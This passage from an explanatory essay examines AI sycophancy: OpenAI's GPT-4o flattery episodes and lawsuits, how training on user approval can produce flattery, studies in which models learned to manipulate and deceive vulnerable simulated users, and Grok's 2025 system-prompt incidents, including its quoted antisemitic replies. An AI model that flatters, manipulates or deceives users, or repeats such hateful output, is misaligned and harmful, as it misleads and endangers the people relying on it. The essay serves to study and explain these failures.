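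This gap may be narrower than it looks. A tester who complains about a model's gushing tone may not use the word "sycophancy", and a Slack conversation might not count as formal testing. The employees, for their part, were speaking months later, when the outcome was known, and people tend to remember their warnings as clearer than they were. Still, OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The dated messages would settle the matter. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 what they contained and who had authorized the release, and OpenAI has not published an answer.

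### How deliberate it was

There is no good evidence that OpenAI intended the flattery. Nobody has produced a document in which anyone at the company asked for it, and the company's rules forbade it. The quick withdrawal of the update is weaker evidence that the flattery was unintended than it seems, because by then users were publicly mocking the product. OpenAI wanted people to like ChatGPT and come back to it, and flattery turned out to be one way to achieve that.

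OpenAI knowingly took a risk in releasing HH. Even by its own account, testers said that something was off, and the company weighed their objection and launched anyway. If the testers named the problem, as the Times's sources say, the case that OpenAI accepted the risk is much stronger. The extent of the flattery was probably an unforeseen side effect, since OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and gave this as its reason for not announcing it properly.

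The case is clearer for GG. By the end of April 2025, OpenAI knew how sycophancy appeared in its own product, and its chief executive had said publicly that more than one update was sycophantic. The company knew that GG still flattered users but kept it for its other strengths. It may have judged the remaining flattery harmless.

OpenAI had also had an earlier sign of trouble. In March, about a month before the launch of HH, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked some lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this "got it on our radar". Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney seems to have got no further than a support forum, whereas these emails reached the chief executive.

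Some employees had worried about such problems for years. In 2020 the app Replika used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial friends, and many of its users fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

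In its May 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. That may be true of ChatGPT, but OpenAI had already seen people use Replika this way, and had parted ways with the app after an internal argument about emotional manipulation.

OpenAI also had some data from autumn 2024, when it worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to analyse surveys from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and run a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. But it is a good reason not to treat frequent use as proof that a product is helping.

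### Usage targets after the rollback

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good, and to build tests for sycophancy into its launch process. In the earlier post, it had said that it would give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". This is better than counting clicks, but it can still reward flattery, since people can enjoy being flattered for a long time. Outsiders had no way to check any of these commitments. When Georgetown Law looked three months later, OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes.

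The next major model, GPT-5, was evidence that OpenAI had done something about sycophancy. GPT-5 became the default in August 2025, and it validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI claims that it gave over two-thirds fewer sycophantic answers than earlier models, according to the French edition of Tom's Hardware. Outside OpenAI, psychiatrists at Stanford working with the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Tom's Hardware also mentions researchers in New York and London who found safety gains in GPT-5.2, a later version.

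OpenAI reduced the flattery within a few months of deciding to try. This counts against a strong form of the fragility explanation, in which developers cannot control how flattering a model is.

Some users hated the change. They found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, which four employees described to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

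The memo sets a target for daily users, and nearly every consumer business has a similar one. It doesn't order flattery, and a company can gain users with a faster app or a better search tool. The target is awkward because six months earlier OpenAI had picked the version that brought people back most often, and that version was sycophantic. A second episode of sycophancy could hardly count as an unforeseen side effect.

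In the same month Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Users could now choose a personality for it, such as "candid" or "quirky". Giving a warm manner to people who ask for it is different from giving it to everyone by default, but the people who ask may include those most at risk from it. From a sample of conversations, OpenAI had estimated that 0.15 percent of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which is 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

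OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o for about six months after replacing it as the default with GPT-5, which the company considered safer. It withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents filed a wrongful-death suit in August, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that seven more suits were filed in California in early November, arguing that OpenAI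 had released GPT-4o without adequate safety work. By October 2026 the company faced dozens of private suits.

The parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, allege in a lawsuit that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for her to stop taking her seizure medication, praised her for refusing a blood test and advised her not to tell her doctor. She died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI withdrew the model.

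Her family's lawyers base part of their argument on the Model Spec, in which the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text is a firm rule that users cannot override, while the guidance against regulated medical advice has less authority. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed" and chose not to.

The comparison is good evidence of what OpenAI prioritized, but weaker evidence that a firmer rule would have saved her. The Model Spec also had a rule against GPT-4o flattering people, and that rule did not prevent HH.

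State governments have taken up the same complaint. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The attorneys general of Arizona and seven other states each filed suit on 14 October, and Texas has also sued.

Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes makes the most direct claim about intent. Her complaint, quoted in Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*, alleges that OpenAI concealed features that make ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic". She alleges that the design draws in people, including minors, to keep them on the platform as long as possible. In a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), she accuses the company of embedding "a trained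 tendency toward agreement". According to the Miami Herald, Florida alleges that OpenAI engineered the chatbot to agree with people because longer conversations produce more data and sell more subscriptions.

If these allegations are true, flattery was an intended outcome, or close to it. The public evidence so far shows that OpenAI measured how often people returned and gave that measurement more weight than a warning, but not that anyone at the company decided to make ChatGPT agree with people to keep them talking. The word "uniquely" is also doubtful, because the 42 attorneys general had also sent their letter about sycophancy to Google, Meta, Anthropic and others.

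The eight state complaints do not amount to eight separate findings. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated their suits, share the same counsel and use large identical passages.

OpenAI's public reply to the states was fairly general. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, wrote that "no system can be perfect", and said it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Its spokesman called Wan's death heartbreaking and said she had used a model OpenAI has since discontinued. None of these remarks address what OpenAI knew when it chose HH or restored GG.

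OpenAI has tried a broader defence in court, though in cases about violence, not flattery. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT can't count as a product, let alone a defective one. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too.

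The argument that a chatbot is not a product matters for the flattery cases because many of them rest on product liability law. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, lists defective design and failure to warn. If other courts agreed with the argument, they could dismiss claims like these without considering why GPT-4o was so agreeable.

A victory for the plaintiffs might not answer that question either. Under strict liability, a maker can be responsible for a defective design it never intended. A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the maker knew or could have known, which is closer to the idea of an accepted risk. The states rely mainly on consumer-protection law, where the main issue is whether OpenAI misled people about how safe ChatGPT was. A court could find against OpenAI on all of these grounds and still believe that nobody there wanted ChatGPT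 to flatter users.

The suits may be more useful for the documents they bring out. Plaintiffs can ask a court to make OpenAI hand over its internal messages, including any from that Slack channel. For now, the claims about ChatGPT's design remain allegations. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) pointed out that none of the eight states' claims had been established in court when they sued.

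### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

On the day the eight states sued, OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec. According to the French edition of Tom's Guide, the document now has five central values, one of which is honesty and transparency. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style instructions, and the tone of an answer should now adapt to each person's preferences.

This sounds a little like the leaked prompt from April 2025, which told GPT-4o to adapt to the user's "tone and preference". The resemblance may not mean much, because a model can match someone's manner and still tell them that their business plan is bad, as the value of honesty requires. But HH was agreeable in both manner and content. Whether OpenAI can now separate the two depends on the training, which the Model Spec doesn't describe.

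Two weeks later, on 29 October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to give shorter answers with less flattery. The chatbot is supposed to stop opening nearly every reply with praise for the question. OpenAI had been working on the problem since long before the states sued, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the update was a response to the lawsuits.

A year and a half after it withdrew HH, OpenAI was still trying to make ChatGPT less flattering. Supporters of the fragility explanation could fairly say this shows that the trait is stubborn. But the update went mainly to people on the Free and Go plans and people who use ChatGPT without logging in. For Plus and Pro subscribers, OpenAI changed only the backup model that takes over when they run out of messages. Their main model may have needed the change less, or OpenAI may have thought these subscribers liked it as it was.

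## How training on user approval produces flattery

OpenAI said that a new reward for thumbs-up clicks had weakened its main reward signal and partly caused the flattery of April 2025. If rewarding approval reliably produces flattery, the company should have expected some when it added the reward, but its surprise is easier to excuse if the effect is unreliable or if most flattery comes from elsewhere in training.

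### From a score to a habit

With nothing to hold it back during reinforcement learning, a model could drift into strange text that happened to score highly, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Researchers often write the strength of that penalty as β (beta). A model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty follows a standard formula:

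trained probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying each answer's original probability by its exponential term, then scaling the results to add up to 1, gives the new probabilities. The change in the odds between two answers depends only on the gap between their rewards, and each equal step in that gap multiplies the odds by the same factor. A small β means a weak penalty, so the reward moves the model further.

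Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can give either a candid answer or a flattering one, which start out equally likely. β is 0.1. The main reward signal gives the candid answer 1.0 and the flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs-up signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. These numbers are invented. The developer changes only the weights of the two signals.

| Weight of main signal / thumbs-up | Candid answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward | Flattering answers after training |
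|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.2% |
| 80 / 20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8% |
| 50 / 50 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 27% |
| 40 / 60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 50% |
| 30 / 70 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 73% |

Raising the weight on the thumbs-up signal from 0% to 20% makes almost no visible difference, but raising it from 50% to 70% turns a mostly candid model into a mostly flattering one. A developer who had seen no effect from an earlier small increase could easily expect the next one to be just as harmless.

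The developer can predict which way the behaviour will move from the scores alone, but also needs β to predict how far. If β were 1 instead of 0.1, moving from 50/50 to 30/70 would raise flattery only from about 48 percent to about 52 percent. This fits fairly well with OpenAI's statement that it had expected a subtle update.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to analyse the problem, although their β is the inverse of the one here. They stress that real training only approximates it. They also show that average scores can mislead even about whether training will increase or reduce flattery. Suppose that candid and flattering answers start out equally common and β is 0.1. Every candid answer scores 0.7, while nine in ten flattering answers score 0.5 and the tenth scores 1.1. Flattering answers average only 0.56, but the trained model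 flatters about 85 percent of the time, nearly always with an answer that scores 1.1.

A developer who looked only at average scores would have predicted the opposite. This supports the fragility explanation, though a developer can guard against the problem by reading the highest-scoring answers before training on them.

Shapira and colleagues use the same mathematics to calculate the smallest penalty on agreement with false beliefs that would stop training from increasing that agreement. In the 30/70 row above, taking 0.1 off the flattering answer's reward would bring flattery back to 50 percent. They did not test this correction, which needs a detector that can distinguish agreement from politeness. They cite 2024 work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty.

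### How agreement gets into the reward

People cannot score every answer during training, so developers using RLHF train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would choose. The reward model gives each answer a score, and in the usual version, the difference between the two scores is the predicted log-odds that people prefer one answer to the other. If people tend to choose answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly.

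In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues reported sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that, after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs. The paper appeared well over a year before OpenAI launched HH.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer and generated 128 replies to each, half agreeing with the user and half correcting the mistake. They then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average than the corrections.

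The reward learned from human choices favoured the user's mistake on a third of questions and the correction on the rest. When the researchers had a model write many replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on the first group of questions and fell on the second. Rewards learned this way therefore need not produce flattery, but one that favours the user's mistake this often is a poor basis for training without checks.

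Human choices themselves show a weaker pattern. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied three public collections of these choices for Meta. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. In the remaining cases, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena) and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew on annotators in five countries.

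Much of this preference was also harmless, because it appeared where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter from human feedback.

Even a modest preference for agreeable answers in the data can have a large effect on the trained model. If two answers differed only in how agreeable they were, people would choose the agreeable one about 59 percent of the time, based on the HH-RLHF figures without ties. The effect on a model that starts out indifferent depends on β, which sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting behavior. The model would also agree 59 percent of the time if it were trained on those choices with β at 1. With β at 0.1, it would agree about 97 percent of the time. Real answers differ in many other ways, so this exaggerates the effect, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues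 did not train a model on the choices they studied.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy grows when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. If they are right, thumbs-up clicks are an especially risky reward, since they always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

The Meta figures fit the conjecture. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers, who only played the part of the user, favoured it by 3.4 points. Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. The three collections also differ in their topics and instructions, so the comparison is only weak evidence for the conjecture.

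### Different answers for different people

The formula applies to each prompt separately. A model can therefore learn to flatter people who reward flattery while remaining candid with everyone else.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with the others, so an average over all users would barely show the problem.

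Because the users were simulated, the experiment could not show how often real people would reward such treatment. But it examined almost exactly the change that OpenAI later made, and it appeared less than six months before HH. Some people in the field could probably have expected trouble from training on users' clicks.

Later measurements also showed that models adjust to the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite agreement and counted how often each model went along with a claim it should have questioned. On average, the models did this 34.2 percent of the time when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0 percent when the user seemed open to it. Human choices also showed a stronger preference for agreement in conversations where the user seemed closed to other views.

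The researchers then placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message. Unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model behind the April episode. A profile of someone else made little difference.

OpenAI had said it had no evidence that ChatGPT's memory generally made sycophancy worse. The Meta experiment provides some evidence that it does, though it used synthetic users and messages designed to provoke sycophancy.

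### Models that agreed before anyone rated them

The evidence so far suggests that training on user approval can produce flattery, but researchers have disagreed from the start about whether it usually does.

Perez and colleagues published an early test of sycophancy in 2022, in which users describe themselves and their opinions and then ask the model for its own view. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), the test showed that large base models already agreed with users and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. But the blogger nostalgebraist repeated part of the test on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy.

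*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough challenge to the usual explanation. The researchers used three small models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose makers have published a copy from each stage of training. They ran three tests on every copy. One measured whether the model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, another was the opinion test from 2022, and the last checked for excessive validation in personal advice.

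After learning from example answers, but before any preference training, the models were on average about as sycophantic as the finished versions. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the advice test, for instance, Tülu 3 went from 47.5 percent as a base model to 74.5 percent after the example answers and 73.7 percent after preference training.

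The likely reason is that the models were trained on far more example answers than preference examples, between 7 and 43 times as many by Yang and colleagues' estimate. They also scored the training data by how strongly it activated a pattern inside the model associated with sycophancy. For all three models, the four highest-scoring sets consisted of example answers. Sets written around personas, which had named characters and often used the words "glad" and "pleased", tended to score high.

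OLMo 3's biggest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came in a final training stage that rewards answers a program can verify, such as solutions to mathematics problems. It is hard to see why that would make a model agree with people about politics or philosophy, so the result is difficult to reconcile with the view that models do only what their rewards encourage. If rewarding correct mathematics produces flattery, developers have reason to complain that flattery is unpredictable.

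Yao and colleagues explain part of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of small open models on multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a line such as "I think the answer is B". All the base models already gave such claims some weight, and more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. That is probably sensible to learn from human writing.

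Caving in during a conversation had a different origin. After a model answered, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version gave way more often than its base model, even when the two had started out equally sure of the answer. If the user named an alternative, most post-trained versions gave up answers they had strongly favoured about as readily as those they had barely favoured.

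This partly conflicts with the findings of Yang and colleagues, whose base models abandoned correct answers very often. The methods may explain the difference. Yang's team had another model write increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with citations, while Yao's team used a bare objection and read the model's probabilities directly. A base model may concede to a well-argued rebuttal simply because similar exchanges in print often end that way.

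There are also limits to how far the results from open models apply to ChatGPT. The models are small, and their makers used fixed collections of preferences, not a live stream of clicks. Larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so the approval of earlier users may have influenced the open models through those examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

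Even taken at face value, their findings explain the flattery in GG, the version OpenAI restored, better than the extra flattery in HH. The formula also allows for flattery that existed before OpenAI rewarded clicks. If a model starts out flattering 80 percent of the time, training with the 50/50 weights from the table only reduces that to about 60 percent, so a reward can discourage flattery and still be too weak to undo what came earlier. Earlier flattery also makes OpenAI's reward for clicks look riskier, because the reward could amplify it.

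### Asking for kindness

Developers can also encourage flattery without training on user feedback. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. This matters for GPT-4o because OpenAI had spent years making ChatGPT warmer.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues show one way training can produce flattery. Developers often have a language model judge answers during training, using written criteria. The researchers had Claude Opus write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness criteria rewarded answers to users that "validate their views", and the social harmony criteria rewarded models that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

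They then trained a small Llama model to satisfy each set of criteria and another to satisfy its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models rewarded for the 20 chosen values went along with mistaken claims 39.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 percent for their opposites. The difference is small, but it appeared for all 20 values. It grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to 3.0 at the end. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 6 points.

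The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble. When they drew 20 at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it, so a developer could not assume that every pleasant-sounding value leads to flattery. But anyone could have seen the problem with the criteria for social harmony by reading them, without a training run.

Personality instructions have had more mixed effects. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, had 13 small open models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more often. Yet most of the models were, on average, less sycophantic when playing a character than when answering as an ordinary assistant.

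The problem is that the chatbot takes the user's side, not that it is friendly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested the two separately. Participants imagined having behaved badly in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't, in either a warm or a neutral style. Replies that took their side made people feel more justified and less willing to make amends. The style had no significant effect on either measure.

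A chatbot could therefore be warm and still tell people they are wrong. But Ibrahim and her colleagues' result suggests that training a chatbot to be warm can also make it more likely to agree with users, so a developer needs to measure warmth and agreement separately.

### Approval and engagement

Some of the lawsuits against OpenAI claim that ChatGPT flatters people because flattery keeps them talking. This engagement argument conflates flattering users with keeping them talking, though a chatbot can do either without the other.

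Approval is what users think of an answer, while engagement is how much they use the product. A student who gets a correct answer in one message may click thumbs-up and leave, showing high approval but very little engagement. Kevin Roose, by contrast, spent two hours with Sydney and came away deeply unsettled. A company that rewarded long conversations would have counted his as a success, but one that rewarded approval presumably would not.

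OpenAI is known to have rewarded thumbs-up clicks and to have looked at return visits when it chose HH. Neither fact shows that it rewarded long conversations. Return visits are a form of engagement too, but they don't measure how long users stay.

The evidence that people approve of sycophancy is fairly good. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. When Reddit users had judged that someone was in the wrong, the models still took that person's side in 51 percent of cases. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done.

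Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 percent higher for quality and said they were about 13 percent more likely to return with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the feature that causes harm "also drives engagement".

That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. Participants said they intended to come back, but nobody checked whether they did. The live conversations all ran for eight rounds, so there was no way to tell whether flattery makes people talk longer. And the flattering chatbot was compared only with a disapproving one, so the results don't show how people would compare it with a balanced one.

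Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, come closer to separating approval from time spent. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to put accuracy first, with two sets of instructions that made it sycophantic to different degrees, and with no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 8.7 percent for the most sycophantic version.

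In the first of two studies, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version lower for respect than the most sycophantic one, with averages of 3.66 and 4.47 out of 5, and were less satisfied with it. But they exchanged about the same number of messages with every version, averaging 3.57 with the accurate one and 3.28 with the most sycophantic. That difference was not statistically significant, and its direction was the opposite of what the engagement argument predicts. A second study, in which 198 people got help with emails, also found no significant difference in the number of exchanges.

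These were short tasks for paid participants, and the policy discussions stopped at seven turns, so they provide little evidence about someone who confides in ChatGPT every night for months. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone, so people may have disliked the accurate version's manner more than its disagreement. Still, approval changed a good deal, while conversation length barely changed.

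The two sycophantic versions also didn't get significantly higher ratings than the version without special instructions, which already agreed with people a lot. Past a certain point, extra flattery may not win more approval. If that holds for ChatGPT, some of HH's success in testing may have come from its other improvements.

Chatbots can flatter users even when their developer has little to gain from long conversations. The Allen Institute for AI is a non-profit with no chatbot subscriptions to sell, yet its OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models were sycophantic. They may have learned some of this from example answers written by commercial models.

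Competition for approval can distort a model's behaviour even without a reward for time spent. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales experiment, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent increase in deceptive marketing, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The audiences were simulated and the study concerned deception more than flattery, but the incentive is similar to the one OpenAI created when it rewarded clicks.

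The people who complained about OpenAI's April update were those who noticed its flattery and minded it enough to post about it, whereas an A/B test counts everybody. A version that slightly pleases most users and appals a few can win on average ratings and return visits, and HH did win on both. Defenders of OpenAI might cite the backlash as evidence that flattery is bad for business, but it shows only that flattery can become so once it is obvious enough to mock, which doesn't rule out a business benefit from milder flattery.

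Commercial pressure still leaves developers considerable choice. The 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, which all want people to use their chatbots. When given no user profile, the models wrongly went along with the user on anywhere from 0.18 percent to 47.88 percent of messages, depending on the model. Differences in the models' age and size probably account for some of that range. But if competition for users made heavy flattery unavoidable, none of these companies should have been able to get the rate below 1 percent.

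## Grok's instructions and what the model did with them

Grok's three episodes in 2025 came at least partly from instructions that someone at xAI had written, whereas GPT-4o's flattery came mostly from training. Comparing an instruction with what the chatbot then wrote should make Grok's episodes easier to explain, but xAI has not published the instruction behind one of them, and it blamed the worst on instructions that outsiders had never seen.

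Most of the incidents happened in public on X, where people tag @grok under a post and the bot replies beneath it, often in under 450 characters. xAI also offers Grok as a private chat, which doesn't use the X bot's system prompt.

### A line about Musk and Trump

In February 2025, within days of Grok 3's release, X users asked it who spread the most misinformation and had it show its reasoning. The reasoning mentioned an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that this instruction kept Grok from naming Musk.

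Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to Fortune (2025), he told users that xAI had reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point". In a post he later deleted, he added that the employee had acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Willison reproduces the post in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*.

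Whoever wrote the line intended its effect. Grok followed an instruction to leave something out, so fragile character training isn't needed to explain what it did. It is still unclear whose intention it was. Nobody outside xAI has confirmed Babuschkin's account, and nobody has contradicted it. Even without an order, an employee could have guessed that the owner would not want to top a list of people who spread misinformation.

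Even if Babuschkin's account was right, one person at xAI could rewrite the chatbot's instructions for every user without a colleague reviewing the change. He thought "the system is working as it should" because xAI let users see the prompt and they had caught the problem. Microsoft had defended Sydney's launch in a similar way, but a colleague could have found the fault in Grok's prompt by reading one sentence.

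The technology news site The Decoder reports that since April 2025, even with the line removed, Grok 2 and Grok 3 have avoided saying who spreads the most disinformation on X, and have described misinformation as opinion that differs from the "mainstream narrative". xAI may have added a new instruction or changed the training, or the behavior may have another cause.

### The missing instruction in May

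In mid-May, Grok began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa when they asked about baseball, animals or taxes. One user asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate, and Grok's reply did not mention baseball.

xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change dated from the early hours of 14 May, according to The Decoder (2025), and xAI restored the previous version. It also began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and promised measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

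xAI did not publish the offending line. The version that circulated came from Grok itself, in a response to the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warns against trusting it because chatbots produce false information, including about themselves. The text still has some value as evidence, since Grok had correctly reproduced its instruction in February. But Babuschkin confirmed the February wording, while xAI has confirmed only the general nature of the May change.

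If the instruction about South Africa included no conditions for when to use it, the model may have used it everywhere, even in an answer about baseball. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially ones that conflict with other instructions. If that was the cause, he said, xAI had released the change without testing it enough.

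Grok's choice of topic changed more than its opinions did. In the baseball reply, it called the white genocide claim "highly debated" and noted that South African courts and officials had described the idea as "imagined". If someone wanted Grok to promote the theory, they got a chatbot that kept bringing it up and then gave both sides, which is odd behaviour but not much of a change in values.

Around the same time, Grok said it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered around six million Jews, because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". An instruction about South Africa doesn't obviously lead to this change in values, but a general instruction to distrust official accounts might. According to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), a prompt update from about that time told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or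 media. Grok blamed a programming error, but a chatbot has little information about its own code.

The person who made the May change presumably wanted Grok to say something about South Africa, but almost certainly didn't want it to do so in answers about baseball. The topic spread to unrelated answers as an unforeseen side effect of careless wording.

Who changed the prompt matters more here than it did in February. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* notes that the change happened at 3:15 AM Pacific time, which led many people to suspect Musk, who grew up in South Africa and was promoting the white genocide claim at the time. The hour and the subject are suggestive, but anyone with access to the prompt could have changed it then. If an employee broke the rules, the episode shows that xAI's controls were weak. If Musk did it, the owner was plainly steering Grok, and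 it would be strange to call the change "unauthorized".

### Two sets of instructions in July

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to overhaul it. On 21 June he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", which he planned to use in training. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. On 4 July he announced, "We have improved @Grok significantly."

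According to the blogger thezvi in *No, Grok, No*, Grok's behavior then worsened in stages. It first became more partisan, writing for example that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". Later, in a thread about films, a user led it step by step from political bias in Hollywood to the claim that Jewish executives dominated the big studios.

On Tuesday 8 July, Grok went much further. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called the children who died in floods at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok commented on the surname with "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which historical figure would deal best with the problem, it answered "Adolf Hitler, no question", and in another reply it recommended camps. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that it also called itself MechaHitler and later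 described the name as "pure satire". Some of its other replies were violent sexual fantasies about members of the public.

People looking for the cause found that xAI had changed the published system prompt around the holiday weekend. At the end of the week, xAI instead blamed older instructions that a code update had reactivated by mistake.

| | Published prompt | Older instructions that xAI blamed |
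|---|---|---|
| In use | From about 6 July | For 16 hours, from about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July |
| Political correctness | Don't shy away from politically incorrect claims, if they are well substantiated | Don't be afraid to offend people who are politically correct |
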